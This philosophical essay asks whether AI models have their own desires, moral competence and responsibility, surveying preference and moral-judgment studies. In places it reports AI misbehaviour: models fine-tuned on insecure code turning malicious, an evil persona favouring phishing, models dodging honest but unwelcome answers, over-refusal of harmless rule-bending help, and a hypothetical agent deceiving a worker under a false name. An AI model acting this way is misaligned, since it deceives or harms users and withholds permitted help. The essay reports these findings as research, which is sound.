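Early versions of this account treated the characters as too fleeting to have desires or intentions of their own. Beckmann and Butlin think later research makes at least some of them look more stable. In several experiments, researchers trained models further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models became malicious on unrelated subjects. One said it would invite Hitler to dinner. The researchers traced the change to a direction in the activations and could strengthen or weaken the malice by moving the activations along it. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in 275 roles. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70%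 of the variation in the activations. In all three models, the most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. Training seems to make the helpful assistant the character the network returns to by default.

| Candidate | In Ruth's case | Stability of its apparent desires |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | The weights behind every user's assistant | Low, because behaviour differs so much between conversations |
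| One running copy | The machines that processed one of her messages | Low, because the same machines serve other users |
| One conversation | The processing of her exchange, with its memory | Higher, unless a prompt changes the character partway through |
| Character | The helpful assistant | Highest, as long as the network is playing it |

Suppose a user persuades the assistant to play a saboteur. If we attribute desires to the conversation, one agent has suddenly reversed its desires, whereas if we attribute them to the character, one character has replaced another and neither's desires have changed. The second description keeps desires stable, but partly by definition, since anyone can make an incoherent thing look coherent by dividing it into enough pieces. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman guard against this by requiring that an interpretation not divide the system too finely. The assistant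 is a better candidate for having desires than a character invented to fit a single odd reply, because there is evidence that it recurs across conversations and has an identifiable basis in the network.

### Do the preferences hold together?

Researchers have tried to measure the stability of models' preferences directly by making models choose between options. In these studies, "prefers" means only "picks more often."

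In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues described pairs of outcomes to models, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked which they preferred. More capable models expressed stronger and more coherent preferences. But these were stated preferences, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people often choose differently from how they say they would, because their statements tend to reflect ideals and what is socially desirable. The paper therefore compares the principles models state with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios, though these scenarios are still hypothetical.

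Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment a model could do either a given number of items or twice as many, and the items were either tedious (putting words in alphabetical order) or creative (inventing metaphors). At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. In another, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. The researchers turned these choices into scores on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of $d$ points gives a probability of winning of

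$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose its favourite about 97% of the time. All 20 models tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would find unwelcome. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough to reduce its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 14%. We would expect this avoidance if the models had a goal of pleasing the user. It is also difficult for Frankish to explain, because someone who only wanted to play the chat game would have no obvious reason to care which questions came up, unless some made the game easier to play well.

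More capable models again had more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model picked A over B, B over C and C over A. However, several models strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position, and the researchers had to remove this effect statistically. The link between capability and avoiding tedium is only marginally significant once Google's Gemini models are left out. Most models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything. Choosing these questions might reflect what a model was already likely to write more than what it desires. Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments in which people receive what they choose, but having to alphabetise 160 words is a penalty only for something that minds doing it. They also mention that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence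 when testing revealed preferences at about the same time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single set of preferences underlies the choices. They gave seven models with publicly available weights four sets of 50 items each. The models compared items in pairs, choosing which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders, with random labels, so that wording, order and labels could not explain an inconsistency.

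Some inconsistency is compatible with stable desires. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee might still choose coffee on some mornings. But if each item has a fixed value and random noise of the same kind affects every choice, the choices must follow a rule. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. Whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half,

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

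If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that models' choices broke this rule by more than noise could explain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such violations remained when the researchers looked only at choices made with the same wording and order.

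They suggest that a model contains several internally consistent orderings and that each choice draws on one of them. The combined choices can then form a cycle, as majority votes can. Suppose the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely. Then A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three, though no single ordering contains a cycle. Allowing several orderings often predicted new choices better than allowing only one. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The figure for human answers was 2.57, but those answers came from many people, so they don't show that one person is as divided as a model.

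These orderings may not be desires. Some models also needed several orderings for the factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about four for half-lives, and the extra ones presumably reflect different guesses rather than different values. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, yet its choices there were inconsistent, so something other than multiple orderings must have caused the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had such orderings.

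The models in this study were fairly small, and both Mazeika's results and Wang's suggest that larger ones would be more coherent. Even so, the finding bears on whether these desires belong to the network or to a single conversation. A network that switches between orderings has no single set of preferences, but a conversation that kept to one ordering might. The study can't show whether conversations do this, because its statistical model treats every choice as independent.

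According to Beckmann and Butlin, Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in one model's activations that tracks how much it likes a task. When the model was the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, a message designed to trick people into giving away their passwords. When the model played an evil character, the same signal became strong for phishing. So the network appears to have machinery for preferring things, and the character determines what it prefers. This favours attributing the preferences to the character, or to the conversation in which it appears, rather than to the network.

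### Goals that people set

Even stable preferences might not give an AI agent goals of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein call an agent's apparent desires parasitic on its instructions, and the thought can be made into a full argument:

1. Everything an AI agent pursues is either a final goal or a means to one.
2. People set its final goals, through training, standing instructions and requests.
3. If somebody else sets a thing's final goals, those goals are not its own.
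4. A means belongs to whoever the final goal belongs to.

It would follow that AI agents have no goals of their own, and that the goals they pursue belong to their developers and users.

People set the final goals when they make a request of a model, but less clearly when they train one. Developers reward some outputs over others, and the resulting dispositions may not be what they had in mind. For example, training a model on insecure code produced a character who admires Hitler, which nobody had asked for. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are also hard to trace to training objectives, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work and have no obvious reason to make them avoid tasks about real estate. If these preferences are final goals, nobody set them deliberately.

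The case of a soldier is an objection to the claim that a goal set by someone else can't be one's own. An officer orders him to hold a bridge, and he digs a trench, rations his ammunition and stays awake all night. The goal came from the officer, but we can't explain the digging without saying that the soldier wants to hold the bridge. A defender of the claim can reply that he wants this only because he wants to protect his country or avoid a court martial, and that the officer didn't give him those desires. On this view, an AI agent has no comparable desires that lead it to follow orders.

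Desires that come from evolution are a good test of that reply, because they don't rest on any deeper desires. People want food, safety and company because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. Nobody chooses to start wanting them, yet they are people's own desires, and no one thinks a hungry man's desire for bread belongs to natural selection. A defender of the reply could point out that developers have purposes and evolution doesn't. But a desire can be someone's own even if another person instilled it on purpose. If parents carefully raise a daughter to love the violin because they want a musician in the family, and they succeed, the love of the violin is hers. Her parents' purpose may affect whether she is free, or how responsible she is for what she does, but it doesn't affect whether she has the desire.

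The claim about means is more clearly wrong. Suppose the soldier blows up a farmhouse to clear his line of fire. The officer set the goal of holding the bridge, but the soldier chose to destroy the farmhouse, and the farmer will want to know why. Similarly, the warehouse might tell its AI agent only to keep the maintenance records accurate, and the agent might then write to Martin under a false name to test his story, a method nobody at the company chose. If the agent has intentions at all, this is one of them, whoever supplied its final goal.

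A defender could instead claim that a goal is one's own only if one really cares about it. *Desire homuncularism* discusses this idea and connects it with Dennett. On its account, something with real cares plausibly has interests and the beginnings of a welfare, while a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely. This is a better objection to crediting AI agents with desires, and it resembles Frankish's point about needs. But it no longer depends on who set the goal, since a machine might care about a goal that people gave it, as the daughter cares about the violin, or be indifferent to one that it acquired by accident. It would also be hard to tell from a machine's behaviour whether it cared. An AI agent that let people stop it halfway through a task might not care about finishing, or it might care about finishing but care more about doing as they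 asked.

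## Whether models act for moral reasons and own what they do

A dog can want a biscuit and know where to find one without being morally responsible for anything. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility also requires a particular kind of control, in which the process that leads to an act responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

They don't require that the agent could have done otherwise. Suppose someone had secretly put a device in Ruth's brain that would stop her if she began to decide to report Martin. For her own reasons, she decides to wait, so the device never switches on. She couldn't have reported him, but she still seems responsible for waiting, because the device played no part in her decision. On this account, a computer program isn't disqualified just because a given input can lead to only one output.

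We can test whether a process responds to reasons by keeping the process the same and varying the reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require a good deal of receptivity, or recognising reasons. The reasons recognised must include some moral ones and form a pattern that makes sense. If Ruth would see a reason to report Martin when one person works near the valve, she should also see one when ten do. Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity, or acting on the reasons one recognises. The process only has to be one that would lead her to act differently in at least one case where she had good reason to. If they required more, weak-willed people, who see what they should do but don't do it, would escape blame.

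Ownership is a separate condition because a process could respond to reasons and still be somebody else's. If a scientist installed a new way of deliberating in Ruth overnight, it might weigh reasons very well, but her first decision the next morning would hardly be hers. Fischer and Ravizza think people come to own their way of deciding by taking responsibility for it. Such a person sees herself as the source of what her choices bring about and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for it, and she bases both views on evidence. People usually take responsibility in this way during childhood, with a lot of help from parents who praise and scold them.

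### Right answers and the reasons for them

In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. This distinction fits the requirement to respond to reasons. A script that ended every reply with "if anyone could get hurt, report it" would have given Ruth better advice than the assistant did, but it would have no moral competence, because it would print the same line in reply to a question about a recipe.

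In simplified notation, let $V(m, n)$ be a model's verdict on a case, where $m$ is the set of morally relevant facts and $n$ is everything else. If the model responds to moral reasons, then

$$V(m, n) = V(m, n') \quad \text{and} \quad V(m, n) \ne V(m', n)$$

whenever $n'$ differs from $n$ only in irrelevant details and the change from $m$ to $m'$ is enough to change what someone ought to do. The script passes the first test perfectly and fails the second. A model that changed its verdict at random would often pass the second and fail the first.

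Researchers have mostly tested something simpler, the verdicts that models reach. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated LLMs' ethical abilities. All but one graded the models' verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference standard, such as the judgments of paid volunteers. Only 41% checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Only three papers examined whether a model could tell that it needed more information, which the assistant should have asked Ruth for.

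Haas and her co-authors identify three difficulties in testing competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Joshua May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026) that LLMs have essentially memorised the internet, including the moral tests that experts designed for people and the commentary on them. A model may therefore answer a famous dilemma well from memory. May and his colleagues want new questions whose familiar answer is wrong, and one of theirs involves artificial insemination and confusing family relationships. A version for Ruth's assistant might mention that engineers had removed the valve from the system a year before Martin forged the record. A model that merely recognised the story of a friend and a forged safety test would still warn her about a leak.

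Another difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral decision, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when it keeps a surprise party secret. The day of the week makes no difference. A model's answer to a single question can't show whether it distinguishes relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the researchers propose varying many features of both kinds in each scenario.

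The remaining difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the test literature, models trained mostly on English express individualistic moral beliefs, while Chinese-trained ones prioritize family and social cohesion. Models also judge the same people differently. In a study of more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit, Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, whereas Claude Haiku cleared that person in 86.9%. At least one of the models must often have been wrong, but it is hard to write an answer key that people everywhere would accept. The test in the formula above partly avoids the need for one, but the testers still have to decide which details are irrelevant, and some societies would think that Martin's age or seniority mattered a great deal.

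### Verdicts that turn on a label

Some details of a moral dilemma are irrelevant on any moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. For example, a model might read that in Case 1 the car would kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, and in Case 2 its three younger passengers. The model had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto had concluded from many such answers that most models, like most people, would rather save humans than pets and more lives than fewer.

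Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 50,000 scenarios. About 80% of its replies were usable, and these gave nearly the same results as Takemoto's. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Swapping the two labels without changing the descriptions also made a notable difference.

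They also found a flaw in the original scenarios. Certain kinds of people appeared more often under one label than under the other, so a preference for a label could look like a moral preference. For example, if the case in which the elderly die were labelled "Case 1" 60% of the time (an invented figure), a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour the young. With balanced scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several of the dimensions and chose more or less at random. These models were highly accurate, whatever the wording, when the cases contained no dilemma.

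An option's label gives no reason at all to kill one group rather than another. If a process reverses its verdict when the label changes from "Case 1" to "(A)", it is not receptive to reasons in that kind of case, however sensible its explanation sounds.

The wording of a question can have the same effect in more ordinary situations. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared LLMs with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025). In their first study, 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act, and the models showed this bias more strongly than the people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in further studies, models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama tended to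 answer "no" more often than "yes", a bias that people don't share.

Either bias could have harmed Ruth. A model with a strong preference for inaction would tend to tell her to wait. A model with a strong preference for "no" would answer "no" to both "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep quiet?", so its advice would depend on how she worded the question. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. If so, the biases don't come mainly from the human text that the models first learned from.

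Other findings suggest that the principles a model states have little to do with its verdicts. MINT Lab's overview describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. The models' answers about values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their answers about cases, compared with between 17% and 38% for people. In a separate study of 20 models, the most advanced ones gave the same verdict across different wordings of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

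### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Ruth told the assistant that Martin was a friend having a hard year. She didn't say that people worked near the valve, and she may not have thought of it as a moral matter at all. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out morally relevant facts, and most tests pick them out for the model by describing little else.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) short descriptions of moral problems. The models had to list the morally relevant features of each problem, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would want to know. People answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then read pairs of answers without knowing their sources and judged which was better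 at each task.

The researchers turned these comparisons into a score $\beta$ for each model, with the human answers set at zero, so that

$$P(\text{a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

In the first experiment, the problems came from published papers. The models did at least as well as people at every task, and four were significantly better at finding the relevant features. GPT-4o scored 0.33, meaning judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new problems that had no morally loaded language and mixed important facts with unimportant ones. On these problems, three models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from about 53% to 41%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people. The models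 still reasoned about a feature as well as people did, and Gemini was better than people at asking for missing information.

This result is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. For each problem, the researchers used the best of several human answers, so the models were compared with people who had put effort into the task. Professional philosophers also answered the second set of problems, and judges rated their answers no higher than other people's. Philosophers may notice no more than anyone else, or the judges may have responded partly to style, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The scores are also relative, so a model's score could fall because the people answering the second set did better.

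Several of the same researchers have since reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write more than 4,500 moral problems and kept 1,000, on topics from family life to the treatment of outsiders. They asked eight contemporary models to list the morally relevant features of each problem, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated short story or an unrelated chat. Software converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the two answers were. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but for all eight models the similarity stayed above the threshold the researchers had set for counting the content as the same.

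This method doesn't need humans or another model to grade the answers, but it tests only whether answers stay the same when they should. A model that listed "harm, honesty, fairness" for every problem would be perfectly stable. To rule that out, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which models did well on problems without noise. The measure may also be too coarse. If noise made a model drop the people near the valve from a list of seven features, the two answers could still be very similar because of the other six. Asking a model to list the morally relevant features also prompts it to look for some, which Ruth's question did not do.

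Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, considers some of these doubts in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He writes that moral sensitivity to short texts "basically seems solved", but that the test may not distinguish well between models, although it did expose a very small model that the noise threw off completely. He has also argued that anyone who summarizes a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done most of the work of analyzing it.

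Two other experiments from his group vary the reasons themselves. In one, users asked for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and breaking them would hurt nobody. A model would be right to uphold the others. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate for both kinds of rule, and Grok helped freely with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, but they also supported bad rules too often. Lazar attributes this to training, and doubts that the models are unable to tell the rules apart.

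The other experiment used "ladders", each a series of seven statements in which something valuable gradually increases. An invented example would run from saving one person to saving seven. Models ranked the statements on a ladder correctly about 97% of the time. The researchers then made the models choose between each statement and some unrelated good, such as preserving a forest, 20 times. If a model really cares about the number of people saved, it should choose to save them more often as the number rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure of coherence, while a model without chatbot training scored 10%. Some of the shortfall may be chance, since 20 choices give only a rough estimate. Still, models, like weak-willed people, seem able to recognise that seven lives are better than six without giving that difference any weight when they choose.

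Fischer and Ravizza are more lenient about acting on reasons than about recognising them, so failures of this kind count less against the models than the label reversals do. The largest reversals come from small or older models, and the recent results come mostly from one research group using its own tests. Those recent results make it reasonable to say that the best current models often respond to the moral considerations in a text. They don't show that the same models would respond equally well during a long task, when nobody has asked them about morality.

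### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that no amount of good behaviour on such tests could make a language model responsible for anything. His argument has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own, which Keshet calls self-attribution.
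3. An agent with both has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. LLMs have neither, so they don't have this kind of free will.

It follows that LLMs are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

According to the first premise, we hold people responsible for acts that express a commitment. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action and can be asked to defend it, unlike someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure. These examples are convincing, but there are cases in between. If Martin had forgotten the valve test, he would not have committed himself to skipping it, yet most people would still blame him. Keshet could answer that forgetting the test shows how little Martin was committed to safety, though this stretches "commitment" to include the lack of one.

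The second premise is about what committing oneself requires. When a person promises to do something, she understands that she is bound to do it. Later she can recognise that she has kept or broken the promise, and she can stand by it or disown it. Keshet argues that this requires thoughts that mean something to her, however an observer interprets them. Dennett would deny that anyone's thoughts have such intrinsic meaning. Committing herself also requires her to regard the action as her own, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by taking responsibility.

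The third premise treats free will as acting for reasons and owning what one does. Keshet does not think a free act has to be unpredictable or uncaused. This matters because LLMs are unpredictable in one respect, and he wants to show that this does not give them free will.

The unpredictability comes from the sampling step that picks each token. Engineers can have it always take the most probable token, or restrict it to a few of the likeliest, or adjust a setting called temperature. If $p_i$ is the original probability of option $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

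$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the earlier made-up figures, the program has a 60% chance of telling Ruth to talk to Martin and a 40% chance of sending her to the safety office. If we treat each reply as a single token for simplicity, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first chance to about 69%. If the engineers have the program always take the most probable token, it rises to 100%, though nothing about the valve, the friendship or the cleaner has changed. Keshet concludes that this variation is only random selection from a learned distribution, and that randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

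He is right about that, so the fact that a model might have answered differently doesn't show that it chooses freely. But his point doesn't show that a model never chooses. Keshet would still deny that the model was responsible for its advice if sampling were switched off, so the denial can't depend on sampling. Whether the model chooses depends on how the network arrives at the probabilities. If Ruth had mentioned that a cleaner worked beside the valve, the network might have put the chance of "go to the safety office" at 95%. A choice, if there is one, would lie in the computation that takes account of the cleaner. The random step afterwards would only add a little noise to the result.

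Keshet therefore needs other support for the fourth premise. He argues that training rewards a model for capturing statistical regularities in language, not for grasping meaning or truth, and that models don't generate text during training. That last claim is true of the first phase, but later phases commonly reward replies the model has written itself, so its own outputs do shape what it becomes.

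He extends the argument to models that reason step by step before they answer. Such a model may produce several lines of argument and settle on the most likely or most consistent one, but in his view it doesn't recognise them as competing reasons or endorse one as its own conclusion. He accepts that a being whose actions were fully caused could still be free if it responded to reasons. He thinks LLMs don't meet this condition, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But describing a network statistically doesn't rule out that it responds to reasons, just as it doesn't rule out that it has beliefs. Researchers can test whether a network's correlations amount to a response to reasons by changing the reasons and seeing what happens, as the studies of moral competence try to do.

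His case is stronger on self-attribution. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and argue in another for breaking them, without any way of reconciling the two positions or treating either as binding on itself. MINT Lab's overview reports a related finding from a study of more than 50 models and 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save others. The models appealed more to duties and rules when reasoning before a decision, and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards. People also give convenient explanations for what they have done, but someone who owns a decision should at least tend to defend it with the reasons that led her to make it.

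Lazar regards coherence as the best evidence that something stands behind a model's judgments. If he is right, researchers can partly measure self-attribution, and models can have more or less of it. Keshet treats self-attribution as all or nothing. He says models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown an output, and that there is no evidence they have a first-person point of view. A more coherent model would presumably not change his mind, since he would see it as a better simulation of someone who stands by what she says.

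### An agent in Minecraft

Frank Martela (2025) argues nearly the opposite in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, where he concludes that AI agents built on LLMs have what he calls functional free will. He takes his conditions from the philosopher Christian List, who holds that a being has free will if it has intentions, faces genuine alternatives and controls its actions through its intentions. To decide whether something meets these conditions, Martela uses Dennett's method, which is to credit it with free will if we have no other workable way to understand and predict its behaviour.

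One of Martela's examples is Voyager, an AI agent that connects GPT-4 to the computer game Minecraft and plays without moment-to-moment instructions. It chooses its next goal based on what it has and where it is, writes a small program to achieve the goal, runs it, and revises it if it fails. It stores the programs that work and reuses them in harder tasks. To predict what Voyager would do next, an observer would have to consider what it was trying to make, what options it had and which of them suited its purpose. Studying GPT-4's weights would not help. He thinks the same is true of his other example, an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik.

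Martela doesn't claim that these systems are conscious, or that their intentions interrupt physical causation. On List's view, alternatives exist when we describe an agent in terms of its options, even if physics determines the outcome. Someone choosing from a menu has several alternatives, though a complete account of her brain might allow only one. So Martela's account, like Keshet's, doesn't require randomness, and Voyager could have functional free will even with its temperature set to zero.

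Keshet replies to such arguments that treating a system as if it had beliefs and intentions helps us predict it, but doesn't establish that its states mean anything to it or that it owns what it does. Interpretationists would disagree, but that is the old dispute about belief, and considering free will adds nothing to it.

The disagreement about ownership is more useful. None of List's three conditions concerns where an agent's intentions came from. On the morning after the scientist rebuilt her way of deliberating, Ruth has intentions, faces alternatives and acts on what she intends, so she has functional free will. Yet it seems unfair to blame her for what she does that morning. The same goes for Spitenik, whose purpose somebody else installed. Martela himself treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. He makes a reasonable case that some AI agents control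 what they do in pursuit of goals, but he leaves open whether that control is theirs in the sense that Fischer and Ravizza require.

### Values that somebody else put there

Many people think a model's values obviously can't be its own, because a company put them there. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is an unusually open example of a company doing this. It describes at length the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it to produce and grade training material. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks for good judgment, though it also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. For now, it wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values.

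Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to regard these values as its own, and says in the document that everyone's character comes from somewhere. That point is a fair reply to the simplest form of the objection. Ruth is loyal to her friends because her mother praised loyalty and punished telling tales, and she chose neither her mother nor the temperament that made her absorb those lessons. If values that come from outside can never be one's own, then nobody owns their values, and Ruth is no more responsible for waiting than the assistant is for advising her to wait.

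Someone who wants to keep the objection needs a difference between training and upbringing. The degree of control is a more promising candidate than deliberateness, since Ruth's mother acted deliberately too. Parents can only talk, reward and set an example, and their children spend half the day with other people. A developer can adjust every weight in a network, test the result, and start again if necessary. We do excuse people somewhat when one person or group has controlled everything they saw and heard from birth. But a developer's control, though greater than a parent's, is well short of complete, because a model's first phase of training exposes it to a vast range of rival opinions that the developer didn't write, and later training produces many dispositions that nobody intended.

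The ability to reconsider seems to matter more than either. Ruth may have thought loyalty the highest virtue at fifteen, and at forty, after the accident, she may decide that her mother was wrong. If she keeps a value despite many chances to drop it, we have good reason to call it hers. A model can do something similar within a single conversation. Lazar relates that when he asked for help with research on getting round unjust rules, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex refused, whereas Claude explained its reluctance and was reassured once he had answered its concerns. But the conversation didn't change Claude's weights. Unless somebody stores it or uses it in training, Claude will be just as reluctant with the next researcher, and it cannot change its own values in the lasting way that Ruth can. Anthropic invites Claude to disagree with the constitution and says that it wants to know when it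 does, but the company decides what to change.

Endorsing values is no substitute for this ability. Claude may well say that it agrees with its constitution, but Anthropic trained it on that document and concedes that Claude's agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the document is right. The agreement is also not strong evidence that Claude has made the values its own. Ruth's upbringing also shaped the standards by which she judges it, but she has had the valve, the cleaner and forty years of dealing with other people to test those standards against, and she has kept what she learned.

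Fischer and Ravizza's condition about evidence raises a similar problem. It requires an agent to see itself, on the basis of evidence, as the source of what it does and as a fair target of praise and blame. A developer could easily train an assistant to say "I gave Ruth bad advice, and you are right to blame me," or, just as easily, to say that it is only a program and that blame makes no sense. If the training alone settles which sentence the assistant produces, neither sentence rests on evidence, and the assistant has not taken responsibility by saying the first. A child who says sorry because her father is standing over her hasn't taken responsibility either, but she can come to see that she hurt someone and that it was fair to be angry with her.

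## Whether a moral agent must be conscious or open to blame

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a lack of feeling is enough to stop computer programs from being moral agents, however well they behave. A child who has hurt her brother can come to understand what she did partly because she knows what pain is like, whereas an AI assistant may never have felt anything.

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves just as the person does but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity and defends people against injustice, and it also insults and betrays them, but it feels no pleasure, pain, sympathy or guilt. She accepts that we can imagine such a thing doing good and harm, as hurricanes do harm. What she denies is that we can coherently imagine it as a moral agent. She regards algorithms as moral zombies of a limited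 kind, since they take over particular human decisions, such as whom to hire, without feeling anything. Her argument has four premises:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous, in the sense of governing itself in response to reasons, and accountable to others for how it treats them.
2. Both of these require moral understanding.
3. Moral understanding requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because only something that has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it.
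4. Algorithms feel nothing.

It follows that algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz reaches the first premise partly by elimination. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly lists eight things people mean by autonomy, and Véliz rejects six of them as tests of moral agency. For example, Véliz rejects managing without help because a tornado does that too, and being true to oneself because someone who always imitates other people can still do wrong. The two that remain are self-government and responsiveness to reasons. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant can deserve blame has good reason to accept the premise, though Floridi and Sanders, who use "moral agent" more broadly, would reject it.

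To support the second premise, Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. She says that the stranger's struggle is not a reason for the robot, only an instruction, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This was a fair description of the software she had in mind in 2021, such as programs that find vulnerable people who might enrol at expensive, low-quality colleges. It doesn't fit a language model assistant, which will often withdraw a recommendation when a user gives it a good reason. Véliz could reply that the assistant changes its answer without understanding the reason, but her argument would then depend on what understanding requires.

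### Ines, a psychopath and a being without pleasure or pain

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. Suppose one of them, Ines, deliberately shuts a car door on a man's fingers. Taken literally, the third premise implies that she doesn't understand what she has done to him. Yet we would surely blame her. She knows that crushed fingers make people scream and that he would give almost anything to make the pain stop.

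Véliz can answer that Ines has presumably been lonely, frightened and disappointed, and can use those experiences to imagine what the man feels. Véliz thinks we can sympathise with a kind of pain we have never had, as someone who has never given birth can want to relieve the pain of a woman in labour. This answer saves a weaker version of the premise, that a moral agent must have felt something bad but not necessarily anything like what it inflicts.

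In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) doubts that our own experiences help as much as this suggests. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and a depressed person could fairly object to being told that it does. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand that making one suffer is wrong, and why. They seem to rely on knowing that the creature suffers, without knowing how it feels. But everyone in Semler's examples has felt something, and she concedes that she hasn't shown that understanding is possible without any experience.

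A psychopath can feel pleasure and pain, may be highly intelligent, and can recite moral rules, but he feels no guilt when he breaks them. Véliz agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents, because psychopaths can report what other people think is wrong without any conviction of their own. If she is right, an assistant's knowledge of moral rules doesn't make it a moral agent, and neither would a capacity to feel pain. Véliz accepts that sentience isn't sufficient for moral agency and claims only that it is necessary, because without it nobody could feel guilt or sympathy.

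She also cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous, and suggests that moral agency may require a minimum sensitivity to pleasure and pain. But Ines feels less physical pain than any psychopath, and someone with her condition can still be kind and conscientious. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they may fall short because they govern themselves poorly, rather than because they lack empathy.

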